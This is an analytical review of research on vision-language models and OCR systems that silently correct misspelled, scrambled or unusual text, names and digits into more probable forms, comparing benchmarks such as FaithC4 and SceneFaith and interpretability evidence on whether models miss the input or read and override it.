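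Even with a sound test, it is easy to confuse the share of errors that are restorations with the share of altered words that were restored. In the invented page, half the errors on altered words were restorations, but the system restored only 7% of the altered words. Lee and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the model Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words". In their table, 27.4% is the share of the model's errors on scrambled words that were restorations. The model got only 3.0% of those words wrong, so it restored about 0.8% of them.

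## Misspelled and scrambled text in images

FaithC4, the perturbation test that Lee and colleagues built, contains 1,455 dense pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They tested 15 systems on these pages: two traditional OCR programs, five VLMs further trained on documents, and eight general-purpose VLMs.

On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by less than 0.8 percentage points for traditional OCR, 0.1 to 3.4 points for the document VLMs, and up to 6.9 points for the general ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this order to the strength of each group's language prior, but the groups overlap considerably. Scrambled words raised the error rate of olmOCR-2, a document model, by 3.4 points, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a general model, by only 1.9. For Gemini-3-Flash, another general model, the rise never exceeded 0.23 points, about as little as for traditional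 OCR. Gemini-3-Flash can hardly have a weaker prior than the small models it outperformed. A strong prior only does harm when it outweighs the evidence, so it probably extracts more information from the image.

### How many words the systems restored

The most alarming figure in the FaithC4 results is that 58.6% of olmOCR-2's errors on scrambled words were "rewritten" words. Like the 27.4% given earlier for Qwen3.5-4B, this is a share of errors, not of all scrambled words. Multiplying each share by the system's error rate on scrambled words gives a rough estimate of how often it restored a scrambled word.

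| System | Type | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.4% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Document | 2.0% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 4.0% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document | 4.8% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
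| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.4% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

olmOCR-2 corrected about one scrambled word in 36 to its normal spelling, and even InternVL3.5-4B, the worst of the 15, copied nearly 90% of them correctly. These error rates are low, but the words were as visibly scrambled as "sdanartd".

The random-letter control is the best evidence that the prior causes these errors. All 13 VLMs did better on random strings such as "xkpmewqi" than on scrambled words such as "sdanartd". olmOCR-2 got 1.4% of the random strings wrong, against 4.8% of the scrambled words, and Qwen3-VL-4B got 1.8% wrong, against 4.0%. The two traditional programs made about the same number of errors on both. VLMs therefore have more trouble with strings that closely resemble ordinary words, since they would have done at least as badly on the random strings if unusual text were simply hard for them to read.

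### Errors on words nobody altered

Altering some words also made the systems misread the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on pages with scrambled words, a 7.3-fold increase. Lee and colleagues give that as the largest increase for a general-purpose VLM. Their table shows a larger one for olmOCR-2, which went from 0.42% to 3.76%, a ninefold increase. Gemini-3-Flash's error rate was 1.2 times as high on the scrambled pages, and the traditional programs' rates were 1.2 to 2.7 times as high.

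Errors on the unscrambled words account for most of the rise in the headline error rates. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. At the rates above, olmOCR-2 gets about two of the scrambled words wrong and restores about one. Among the other 555 words, it makes roughly 19 more errors than it would on a clean page, which accounts for most of its 3.4-point rise in word error rate.

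Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and collateral damage share a cause, because systems with a high share of rewriting also tend to have more collateral damage. They may be right, since a decoder's output becomes part of its context and trouble with one word could easily disturb the next few. But a system that skipped a line would also make more errors on both altered and unaltered words, and the paper does not sort the errors on unaltered words by type.

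### Chinese and Korean

The same models usually lost more accuracy in Korean than in English. GPT-5.4-mini's word error rate rose by an average of 4.2 points across the three kinds of alteration, compared with 1.5 in English, and even Gemini-3-Flash's rose by up to 2.1. Tesseract is not a good alternative for Korean, since it gets 40% of words wrong on clean pages.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so Lee and colleagues altered blocks of four characters, left out scrambling, and measured character error rates. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate fell very slightly. Gemma4-E2B's rose by about 8 points, but it processed only 255 of the 500 pages without breaking down. Several general models were as robust as Tesseract, and the document model LightOnOCR-2 got worse by up to 3.5 points, more than most of the general ones. These results don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that traditional OCR, document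 VLMs and general VLMs keep the same order of robustness in all three languages.

### One wrong letter

Real misspellings are usually milder than a scramble, but VLMs seem to handle them much worse. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes a compact OCR model of the same name, introduced CHAOS-Bench, a test that uses page images from academic papers. According to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), which describes a rival model, the test changes one character in two or three words per page and counts how many of the changed words the model keeps in its output. HunyuanOCR-1.5 kept 14.15% of them, the best result in its own paper's comparison. MonkeyOCRv2 improved on that by 3.7%, so the best result is still fewer than one changed word in five.

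One model copies 95% of scrambled words on one test, while another keeps 14% of misspelled words on a different test. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because a single model's results also vary widely between tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, tested the small model Qwen3.5-2B on CHAOS-Bench and on GlitchText, a set of familiar Chinese and English passages with deliberate errors, printed on a plain background. It preserved 4.0% of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench. On GlitchText, it copied 76.5% of them as printed and restored 14.9% to the original. The related model Qwen3-VL-2B preserved 2.4% on CHAOS-Bench, and on GlitchText it copied 83.9% and restored 8.3%.

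The GlitchText figures are shares of all altered words, unlike the FaithC4 percentages, so readers can treat them as rates of rewriting. The CHAOS-Bench scores are harder to interpret because they count any failure to reproduce the word, including a skipped paragraph. Qwen3-VL-2B scored only 46 out of 100 on a general document test, so some of its misses are probably ordinary failures rather than rewrites.

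Wang and colleagues found evidence that a model can fail to copy a changed letter in the small print of an academic page even when the letter is legible to it. They made 1,000 such pages, each with a single letter replaced in three or four words, and Qwen3.5-2B preserved 7.2% of the altered words. After further training that rewarded faithful copying, it preserved 98.1% on the same pages, so the letters must have been legible to it. It also used more tokens for the same altered words, an average of 1.2 each before the training and 3.8 afterwards. Common words often take one token and odd strings take several, so before the further training, the model had probably been writing ordinary words.

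Two features of the tests would explain much of the gap with FaithC4. First, a word with one wrong letter is still very close to its original, so the evidence against the ordinary spelling comes from a single character, while the prior for the whole word stays high. Second, on a page with 44 broken words, a decoder already has nine nonsense words in its own output when it reaches the tenth, so it should give another one a higher probability. With only two or three altered words, the context stays ordinary throughout. The second explanation is a guess, because neither FaithC4 nor CHAOS-Bench compares pages with few errors to pages with many errors of the same kind.

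The length of the output matters too. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, built GlitchText to study what they call "reciting" rather than reading, where a model relies on its memory of a familiar passage. They found that the models relied less and less on the image as the output grew longer. A test on single words could therefore miss errors that appear halfway down a page. (Their paper takes its name from a method for reducing these errors, which belongs with the remedies.)

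### Signs and photographs

A sign or label has few words around it, but the scene can still suggest what its text should be. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Lin and colleagues (2025) edited photographs to change "MOTEL" on one sign to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" on another to "PULLa". The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

They then selected 1,740 samples from public image collections for a benchmark called TextHalu-Bench, looking for isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o scored 45.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2 and the older LLaVA-1.5 21.4. These scores don't measure how often models override the input, because the benchmark mixes reading tasks with questions about meaning and favors difficult images, with hidden or low-contrast text, where the input may not determine the correct reading.

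In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) designed a cleaner test, SceneFaith, and ran it on newer models. SceneFaith has 781 generated images in which a misspelled word appears in a scene that suggests the correct spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They accepted an image only if the misspelling was readable in a crop without the scene. A red box marks the word, and the prompt asks for only that text. All 15 models turned some of the misspellings back into ordinary words.

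| Model | Copied as printed | Restored | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash restored 11% of the words here, although none of its errors on scrambled words in FaithC4 were restorations. Part of the difference probably comes from the milder misspellings and part from the scene. When Cheng and colleagues replaced everything outside the red box with gray, the restoration rate fell from 9.0% to 2.4% for the closely related Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 12.2% to 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 29.6% to 11.0% for GPT-5.2. Correct readings rose by similar amounts, so the models weren't just making other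 errors instead. But the gray background also removes clutter and nearby text, which may explain some of the improvement. In a further test with 150 words, Cheng and colleagues kept a scene around each word but varied what it suggested, which gives a smaller but more trustworthy estimate of the scene's effect. Eleven models restored an average of 11.2% of the words in scenes that supported the ordinary spelling and 6.9% in scenes that encouraged exact copying, such as those suited to an identifier.

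The remaining errors seem to depend on the spelling itself. Cheng and colleagues used a small text-only language model to measure how much more probable the ordinary spelling was than the misspelled one. The models restored the ordinary spelling of 20.5% of the words in the fifth of images where this gap was smallest, and 38.0% in the fifth where it was largest. The correlation is weak (about 0.26), but a small language model only roughly approximates the prior of a much larger one.

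The two benchmarks seem to contradict each other about long words. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none of the 138 words with eight or more. In SceneFaith, the restoration rate rises with length, from 14% for words of four or five characters to 45% for those of ten or more. The kind of alteration can explain the difference. Scrambling the inside of a long word leaves few letters in place, whereas one extra letter, as in "dolphiin", leaves the word almost intact, and the longer the word, the smaller the change. Lee and colleagues' result also rests on only 20 restored words, so their conclusion that rewriting stops sharply at eight letters is probably too strong. Nor does it show that models accurately transcribe long words with ordinary typos.

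SceneFaith uses AI-generated images chosen to create a conflict, so 11% is not the rate to expect on real street signs. GPT-5.5 helped check the images and was also one of the models tested. The misspellings include swaps of lowercase "l" and "i", as in "ieopard", and the models corrected about 60% of those. Some of these errors may be misreadings that happen to produce the right word.

Context can also come from arithmetic. In *DiploMat* (2026), a study of handwritten sums, a VLM transcribed an answer to 37 × 9 as the correct 333, although the writer had put a 5 in place of one of the 3s. On clean images, the VLMs made such corrections more often than the shapes of the digits alone would predict. On images with scan-like damage, 7 of the 10 models showed the effect clearly enough to count, short of the 8 that the study had required in advance. This error would be especially serious in a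 system used to mark homework, because it hides the student's mistake from the teacher.

### Old books in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional recognizers, Kraken and Tesseract, on real scans of 90 pages from Ancient Greek editions and 3,197 lines from printed Arabic books. The Kraken versions had been trained on similar books, and Tesseract mainly on synthetic or modern print. They ran separate perturbation tests on newly rendered text. The table gives the median character error rate on the scans and the median rise, in percentage points, when letters were altered most heavily in the perturbation tests.

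| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Rise on altered Greek | Rise on altered Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.5 | 26.2 |

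Accuracy on the scans is a poor predictor of accuracy on altered letters. Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B tie at 4.1% on the Greek pages, but LightOnOCR-1B loses more than four times as much on altered letters. Tesseract is the worst system on the Arabic scans, but it doesn't depend much on recognizing the words and loses less than any VLM on altered Arabic.

These rises are much larger than those in FaithC4, mainly because they come from the heaviest alteration tested, whereas FaithC4 changes about 5% of characters. Shuffling whole words had little effect by comparison, and most of the changes for VLMs were not statistically significant. In this test, the models seem to have depended far more on familiar spellings than on familiar sentences.

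On the scans, the VLMs' wrong words were more often real words than those of the traditional recognizers. Some VLMs also repeated a word endlessly, inserted formatting code or put Latin letters into Arabic lines, which neither Kraken nor Tesseract ever did. A proofreader can easily spot a repeated word or a stray tag, but a spelling checker will miss a wrong word that exists in the dictionary, and in an ancient text the proofreader may miss it too. Such a substitution doesn't always mean that the model ignored the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each written token depended on the image and found that this varied from model to model.

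### Pages with no words at all

DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into a small number of vision tokens, the units that an image encoder passes to the language model. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the system's accuracy comes from the image and how much from the language model filling in likely text. They rendered the text of 112 English pages in several versions, including one with absurd words in key places ("breadflutter" for "butterfly") and one made entirely of random strings of letters. The table shows precision in three of the system's modes, from Tiny, with the fewest vision tokens of the three, to Base, with the most.

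| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words in key places | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random strings only | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The paper's summary reports a fall from about 90% to 20%, which describes Tiny mode only. In Base mode, absurd words cost the system 0.6 points, so it hardly needed the sentence to make sense once it had enough of the image. This also helps to reconcile the result with the Greek and Arabic tests, where changes in word order mattered little. A system leans on the wider sentence mainly when the image gives it too little. (Liang and colleagues also tested fully shuffled words, but their results for 5% and 10% shuffling are identical in every row while the averages differ, so at least one set is wrong.)

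Some errors are clear cases of rewriting. Given "has ayreadl", the system wrote "has already". The random pages had no ordinary words to restore, and there it turned "qUtjpy" into "u'qtippy", which looks slightly more pronounceable.

Other systems also scored lower on the random pages. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general VLM, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, and the document model MonkeyOCR-3B fell from 97.4% to 80.0%. PaddleOCR-v5, which separates finding the text from recognizing it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. MinerU, which Liang and colleagues also class as a traditional pipeline, scored 8.9% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single box.

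Liang and colleagues conclude that the language prior inflates accuracy by 60 to 80% under compression. This goes too far, partly because random strings in mixed upper and lower case are also harder for reasons unrelated to repair. An isolated "O" looks much like an "o", and a page of nonsense takes many more tokens to write than a page of English with the same number of words. PaddleOCR-v5's 89.5% shows that most of the text was legible, but PaddleOCR-v5 doesn't have to write long sequences of tokens. "Inflates" is also an odd word for help with ordinary text, which is what people mostly want to read. The experiment does show that little accuracy remains without that help.

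Random strings were the easiest altered words for VLMs in FaithC4, but VLMs do very badly on them here. The two results are compatible because FaithC4 replaces only about 4% of the words on a page and leaves the rest as normal English, so the model has to copy just an occasional odd string. Liang and colleagues' pages consist entirely of random strings.

### Larger and newer models

Lee and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 on the English pages. The error rate on clean text fell from 0.39% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.14% for the 9-billion one, but the average rise on altered text did not shrink steadily with size. It was 1.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.8 at 2 billion, 1.3 at both 4 and 9 billion, and 1.2 at 27 billion. The older Qwen3-VL family was just as irregular. Small differences in these figures mean little, since the rise for Qwen3.5-4B on scrambled words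 is 1.5 points in the comparison of sizes but 2.3 in the main results, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

In SceneFaith, larger versions of Qwen3-VL corrected more of the misspellings, with the rate rising from 19.5% at 8 billion parameters to 27.5% at 32 billion and 32.4% at 235 billion. They made fewer errors of other kinds, so the share of words they copied correctly stayed at around 61 or 62%. A stronger tendency to correct seems to have offset their better reading.

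Versions that reason in writing before they answer did worse at the two smaller sizes. The share of text restored rose from 19.5% to 37.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 27.5% to 44.4% for the 32-billion model, but barely changed for the 235-billion model. In one case, the ordinary 8-billion model correctly copied the printed word "uher". The reasoning version wrote "uher" in its notes, followed by a doubt about the word, and then answered "usher".

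## Whether the system misses the input or sees it and overrides it

The reasoning model that wrote "uher" in its notes and then answered "usher" had clearly read the word. Most systems leave no notes, and we can't tell from a wrong word alone whether the network lost the letters during processing or kept them but the prior outweighed them. Both count as overriding, since the definition is based only on the input and the output, but they need different fixes. A sharper scan or a better image encoder might help if the letters never reach the decoder. If they do reach it, changing the prompt, the training or the choice of tokens may be enough.

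The two hypotheses make at least partly different predictions. Some concern attention, the weights that determine how much each step of the network draws on each part of the image and the text. Others concern internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes.

| Measurement | If the system misses the letters | If it reads them and the prior wins |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to an altered word | No more than for an ordinary word | As much or more |
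| Internal representation | Like that of the ordinary word | Different from it |
| Answer when asked about one letter | Wrong | Right |
| Probability of the written word without the input | About the same | About the same or higher |

The last row hardly separates the hypotheses, which matters for one popular measurement discussed below.

### One digit, two questions

The simplest test is to ask the model about a single character, because this requires no access to its internals. *DiploMat* placed a pixel-identical handwritten digit at the end of two sums. The digit made the first sum correct, but the second needed a different digit. When asked to transcribe the whole equation, all ten open VLMs wrote that other digit more often in the second sum than in the first, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points. When they were asked only about the digit, the difference shrank to between 0 and 4.4 points.

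The other digit was the one VLMs most often confuse with the written digit, which makes the effect look larger. With a randomly chosen digit, the effect was about two thirds as large and stayed above zero in nine of the ten models.

In a further test, models had to give both answers in one reply, first the digit and then the equation. For the second sum, up to 13.7% of a model's replies gave the digit as written and then changed it in the equation. No model did the reverse in more than 1.4% of replies, a difference that is hard to explain as a failure to see the digit.

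Ambiguous digits probably don't explain all the corrections. In the main test, about half (218 of 431) fell on digits that the same model read as written in all three attempts when the operator and equals sign were removed. When the models copied the same equations from typed text, none corrected more than 0.7% of them. This fits the idea that the models weigh the evidence in the input against prior expectations, since typed characters leave almost no doubt and an image always leaves a little. *DiploMat* acknowledges that a model might weigh the image against the arithmetic only while it writes the equation, which is a version of the second hypothesis.

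An intervention inside the network supports the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped two models from using the numbers before the equals sign while writing the result, corrections of the second kind of sum fell from 29.7% to 7.0% in one model and from 20.7% to 2.7% in the other. So the calculation was driving the change. On a separate set of equations, though, ordinary misreadings fell along with the corrections, and only one of seven models showed a clear drop in corrections relative to misreadings.

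### Inside one model as it reads a scrambled word

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3-VL-4B, using their test with one word highlighted in yellow on each page. Each of the 500 words appeared in its normal spelling, scrambled, with lookalike letters, and replaced by a random string. The model restored the original word for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the words with lookalike letters, but never for the random strings.

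Lee and colleagues then compared the model's attention to each altered word and to its normal spelling as the model began to answer. At layer 4, attention was 2.1 times the normal level for scrambled words, 1.7 times for lookalikes and 1.3 times for random strings. It dropped below the normal level around layer 12 and rose again later, reaching 1.9 times for scrambled words at layer 32. They conclude that the model detects the alteration but does not use that information in its answer.

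The ratios don't establish that conclusion, because they are averages over all the words and the model restored only about one scrambled word in 20. They therefore mostly reflect words that it didn't restore, and the extra attention may even have allowed the model to copy many of those correctly. Among the scrambled words, attention was about a quarter lower in the group that contained nearly all the restorations than in the groups that contained none.

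The representations are more revealing but easy to misread. Lee and colleagues recorded the model's state at the last position before its answer and measured how similar it was for the normal and altered spellings, with 1 meaning the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12 of 36, more likely because the text had not yet reached that position than because the model had missed the alteration. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared images with copies whose text they had erased, and found that in Qwen models the erasure has its largest effect about halfway through the network. (In Phi-4 and InternVL the effect peaks much earlier, at 6% to 25% of the depth.) In the FaithC4 probe the states begin to separate at layer 16, and by the last layer the similarity is 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random strings.

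Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter where the altered and normal spellings produced the most similar final states. Lee and colleagues give the rate for this quarter as 4.66%, but that is 19 out of all 409 scrambled cases. The quarter contains about 102 cases, so its rate is about 19%.

The model restored the words whose alteration had barely changed its last-layer state, but this is only weak support for the first hypothesis. The last layer comes just before the output, and its state largely determines the first token of the answer. A model that is about to write "standard" for both "standard" and "sdanartd" will be in similar states at that layer, however well it read the letters earlier. Sorting the words by their similarity at layer 20 or 24 would be a fairer test.

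In about 4% of the altered cases, the model's answer resembled neither spelling and was usually a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" when the highlighted word was "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism as rewriting, but with the representation too disturbed for the prior to recover the right word. However, the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the words in their normal spelling. In many of these cases, it had probably just failed to find the highlighted word.

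### What the image adds to each token

Another approach is to take the image away. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave three VLMs their own transcriptions of the Greek and Arabic scans and computed the probability of every token twice, with the image and without it. The difference is the image gain:

**image gain = log p(token given image, prompt and earlier output) − log p(token given prompt and earlier output)**

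A gain of 0 means the image made no difference, and a gain of 2 means it made the token about seven times as probable. Contrastive decoding, one of the remedies, uses the same kind of comparison to choose tokens.

In the smudged "Thomsen" example, the prior alone gives "o" a probability of about 98% after "Thoms". With the image, the probability falls to about 77%, so the image gain for the "o" that the system writes is ln(0.77/0.98), or about −0.24. A system that missed the letter altogether would give "o" 98% both times, for a gain of 0. Both gains are low, so we can tell from a low gain that the system didn't need the image to write the token, but not whether it read the image. A high gain is more informative, because the prior alone can't explain a token that is far more probable with the image than without it.

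The table gives the median gains for three kinds of token. In the middle column, the model got the letters right but an accent or similar mark wrong. In the last column, it wrote different letters in the same script, producing a different word.

| Model and language | Correct | Wrong accent or mark | Different word |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B, Greek | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
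| Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| olmOCR-2-7B, Arabic | 4.43 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | 3.88 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic | 4.12 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared errors on the same page of Greek text. olmOCR-2's fluent substitutions depended less on the image than its accent errors did, by 0.31. Qwen3-VL-8B's fluent substitutions depended more on the image than its accent errors, by 0.68, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. The olmOCR-2 substitutions look like words the model could have written from the preceding text alone. Qwen3-VL-8B must have taken something from the page. It may have read part of a word and completed it wrongly, which would combine the two hypotheses.

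The split disappears in Arabic, where wrong words had lower gains than accent errors in all three models. Even there, the image made a typical wrong token between 4 and 34 times as probable, so the models were still using the page.

Image gain also can't be used as a simple error detector. Qwen3-VL-8B's median image gain is lower for correct Greek tokens than for wrong ones, because a predictable token gains little from the image even when it is right. Since these scans show ordinary printed text, many of the substitutions are probably failures to read difficult print rather than corrections of odd spellings.

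### Changing the model's internal state

Attention, similarity and image gain all describe what accompanies an error. To find out what causes it, researchers have to change something inside the network. Activation patching does so in three steps:

1. Run the model on one input and save its internal state at a chosen layer.
2. Run it on a second input and replace its state at that layer with the saved one.
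3. Check whether the answer changes.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue banana. When asked for the banana's color, a model sometimes answers "yellow". The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the color from the model's internal states, and these worked about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". This correlational result suggests that the internal states contained the correct color even when the model answered wrongly, but a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses.

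So they patched the states from a normal yellow banana into the run on the blue one. In the nine models they tested this way, between 60% and 84% of the answers changed from the visible color to the usual one. Patching only the image positions produced most or all of this effect. Patching only the text positions changed at most 2% of the answers, and patching only the last position at most 1%. The color information at the image positions therefore helps determine the answer.

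This supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Replacing every image state with one from a yellow banana is much like replacing the picture, and the changed answers were ones the model had originally got right. The patching therefore shows that correct answers depend on the image. For the wrong answers, the evidence that the model had encoded "blue" still comes from the classifiers.

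*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that kind of evidence. Three VLMs answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. But patching those layers changed at most one answer in 50, and Zhang concludes that the readable signal had no causal effect on the output.

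The warning is sound, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Zhang patched one position at a time, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching a single position did almost nothing even where the image plainly mattered. The patches also came from pictures whose correct answer was the opposite answer, so there was little reason to expect them to produce the right one. It is also not very surprising that one of two possible answers ranks first in at least one of a dozen or more layers.

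Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five VLMs a blue strawberry and asked either what color it was or what color strawberries usually are. They then disabled less than 5% of the attention heads, the units that move information from one position to another. Most of the disabled heads were in the second half of the network. Disabling them changed the models' answers to the "usually" question in 68% to 96% of cases, typically from the stored color to the visible one. It changed their answers about the visible color in at most 7.5% of cases.

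This is good causal evidence that a VLM can represent a visible fact and conflicting stored knowledge at the same time, and that a few late components determine which one it outputs. A correction in a transcript might arise in the same way. But the "usually" question calls for stored knowledge, so the heads were doing what the question required. The asymmetry also weakened when Lietzow and colleagues selected the heads by varying the picture instead of the question. Disabling the heads selected this way changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible color.

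Work on text has so far traced cases where the model reads correctly. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept the model's attention fixed and swapped only the content that certain attention heads took from that character's position in the image. In running text, the swap shifted the odds toward the swapped-in character by a factor of about 90, compared with about 2 for randomly chosen heads. A few heads can therefore carry the identity of one small character from the image to the output.

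Huangfu and colleagues found that these heads largely overlap with the ones that copy words from earlier text. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, had reported little similarity between the two groups. The results may differ because Baek and colleagues asked questions about particular pieces of text, while Huangfu and colleagues used full transcription. Huangfu and colleagues also kept only pairs that the model read correctly, so their result doesn't directly show what happens when a model overrides a word. Making the same swap between an altered letter that a model copies and one that it corrects would test the two hypotheses much more directly than color questions do.

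### The source sentence's share in a translation

Translation research has a counterpart to image gain. A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the translation it has written so far. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit among all these words, with shares that add up to 100%. The source tended to receive a larger share in models trained on more data.

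*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used the source's share to find hallucinations. Researchers call a translation detached when it is fluent but has almost nothing to do with the source. A low source share identified the most severe cases about twice as accurately as earlier methods. The first hypothesis is therefore roughly right for detached translations, because the translator hardly used its input.

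The method is less likely to catch a single overridden word. If a translator treats a misspelled French word as the ordinary one, nearly all the information in the translation still comes from the source, so the source's share should stay high, as it would in an attentive translation.

Both studies used encoder-decoder translators, which keep the source separate from the output. A large language model receives the source in the same stream of text as its instructions and any examples, so an analyst first has to decide how to count the instructions and examples. The older percentages therefore don't directly apply to large language models.

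### Which hypothesis fits which system

For VLMs, the evidence better supports the hypothesis that the system sees the input and overrides it. The main evidence comes from handwritten sums, where a model could report a digit correctly and change it a moment later. The evidence from misspelled words is weaker and differs between models.

| Evidence | Systems | Hypothesis it favors |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, two questions | Ten open VLMs, to very different degrees | Read and overridden |
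| "uher" in the notes, "usher" in the answer | Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning, one example | Read and overridden |
| Highlighted scrambled words | Qwen3-VL-4B | Neither clearly |
| High image gain for wrong Greek words | Qwen3-VL-8B | Read at least in part |
| Low image gain for wrong Greek words | olmOCR-2-7B | Either |
| Recolored objects | VLMs from several families | Read and overridden, for colors |
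| Low source share | Older encoder-decoder translators | Missed, for detached translations |

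## Rare names, dates and identifiers

When a system corrects an ordinary word, it usually finds the word the writer meant, because the rest of the sentence narrows the choice. A sentence does much less to narrow the choice of a name. After "I enclose a letter from Mr", any reader expects a surname, but nothing in those words favors Thomsen over Thomson. Splitting the prior for a surname into two factors shows why:

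**p(Thomsen given context) = p(a surname comes next) × p(Thomsen given that a surname comes next)**

The first factor is the same for every surname, so it drops out when the system compares two of them. The choice then depends mostly on how common each name is, which always favors the more common one. Having already read "Thomsen" correctly elsewhere in the letter would help the system, but this isn't possible for a name that appears only once.

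The risk of error in dates and reference numbers depends on whether a much more probable form closely resembles the one on the page.

| On the page | Close alternative | How strongly the prior favors the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Thomsen | Thomson | Strongly, because the name is more common |
| 31 June 1975 | 30 June 1975 | Strongly, because June has 30 days |
| 12 May 1957 | 12 May 1975 | Hardly, unless the rest of the file dates from 1975 |
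| B0CNSR37BD | B0CNSR87BD | Not at all |

The handwritten sums fit this pattern, since the arithmetic made one digit far more probable than the others.

### Changed names in a dictatorship's files

Gardella and colleagues tested 18 traditional and VLM-based OCR configurations on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best VLM had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional program, docTR. On a page of 2,000 characters, that would be about 34 wrong characters for the VLM and 115 for docTR. The error rate doesn't show whether those 34 characters are scattered commas and accents or four people's surnames.

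Gardella and colleagues also examined the transcripts themselves and found four recurring types of failure. One was incomplete transcription. Some VLMs skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page, while others started well and then kept repeating the same tokens, often after a long row of dots. This type of failure does raise error rates, because so much text is missing or repeated.

Models also corrected spelling that the prompt had told them to preserve. The corrections were erratic, and one model kept "permamentes" (for "permanentes") but corrected "avejas". "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep), so even this routine correction depends on context. docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, but it misread some of the misspelled words. Surya, a VLM that corrected less Spanish than the others, often chose an English word when the scan was ambiguous. Gardella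 and colleagues suggest that a prior biased toward English could explain both behaviors.

The VLMs also added text. Some inserted invented names into lists of people, even when the lists were clearly legible. These entries are hallucinations rather than cases of overriding. Where part of a page was unreadable, different VLMs filled it with different words, which suggests that the words came from their priors.

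The most worrying errors were substitutions, in which a VLM copied a sentence correctly except that it replaced a person's name or a country with a different one. The sentence still read naturally, and the original was clearly legible in most of these cases. A historian searching such a transcript for a person could miss a document that names them or find one that doesn't.

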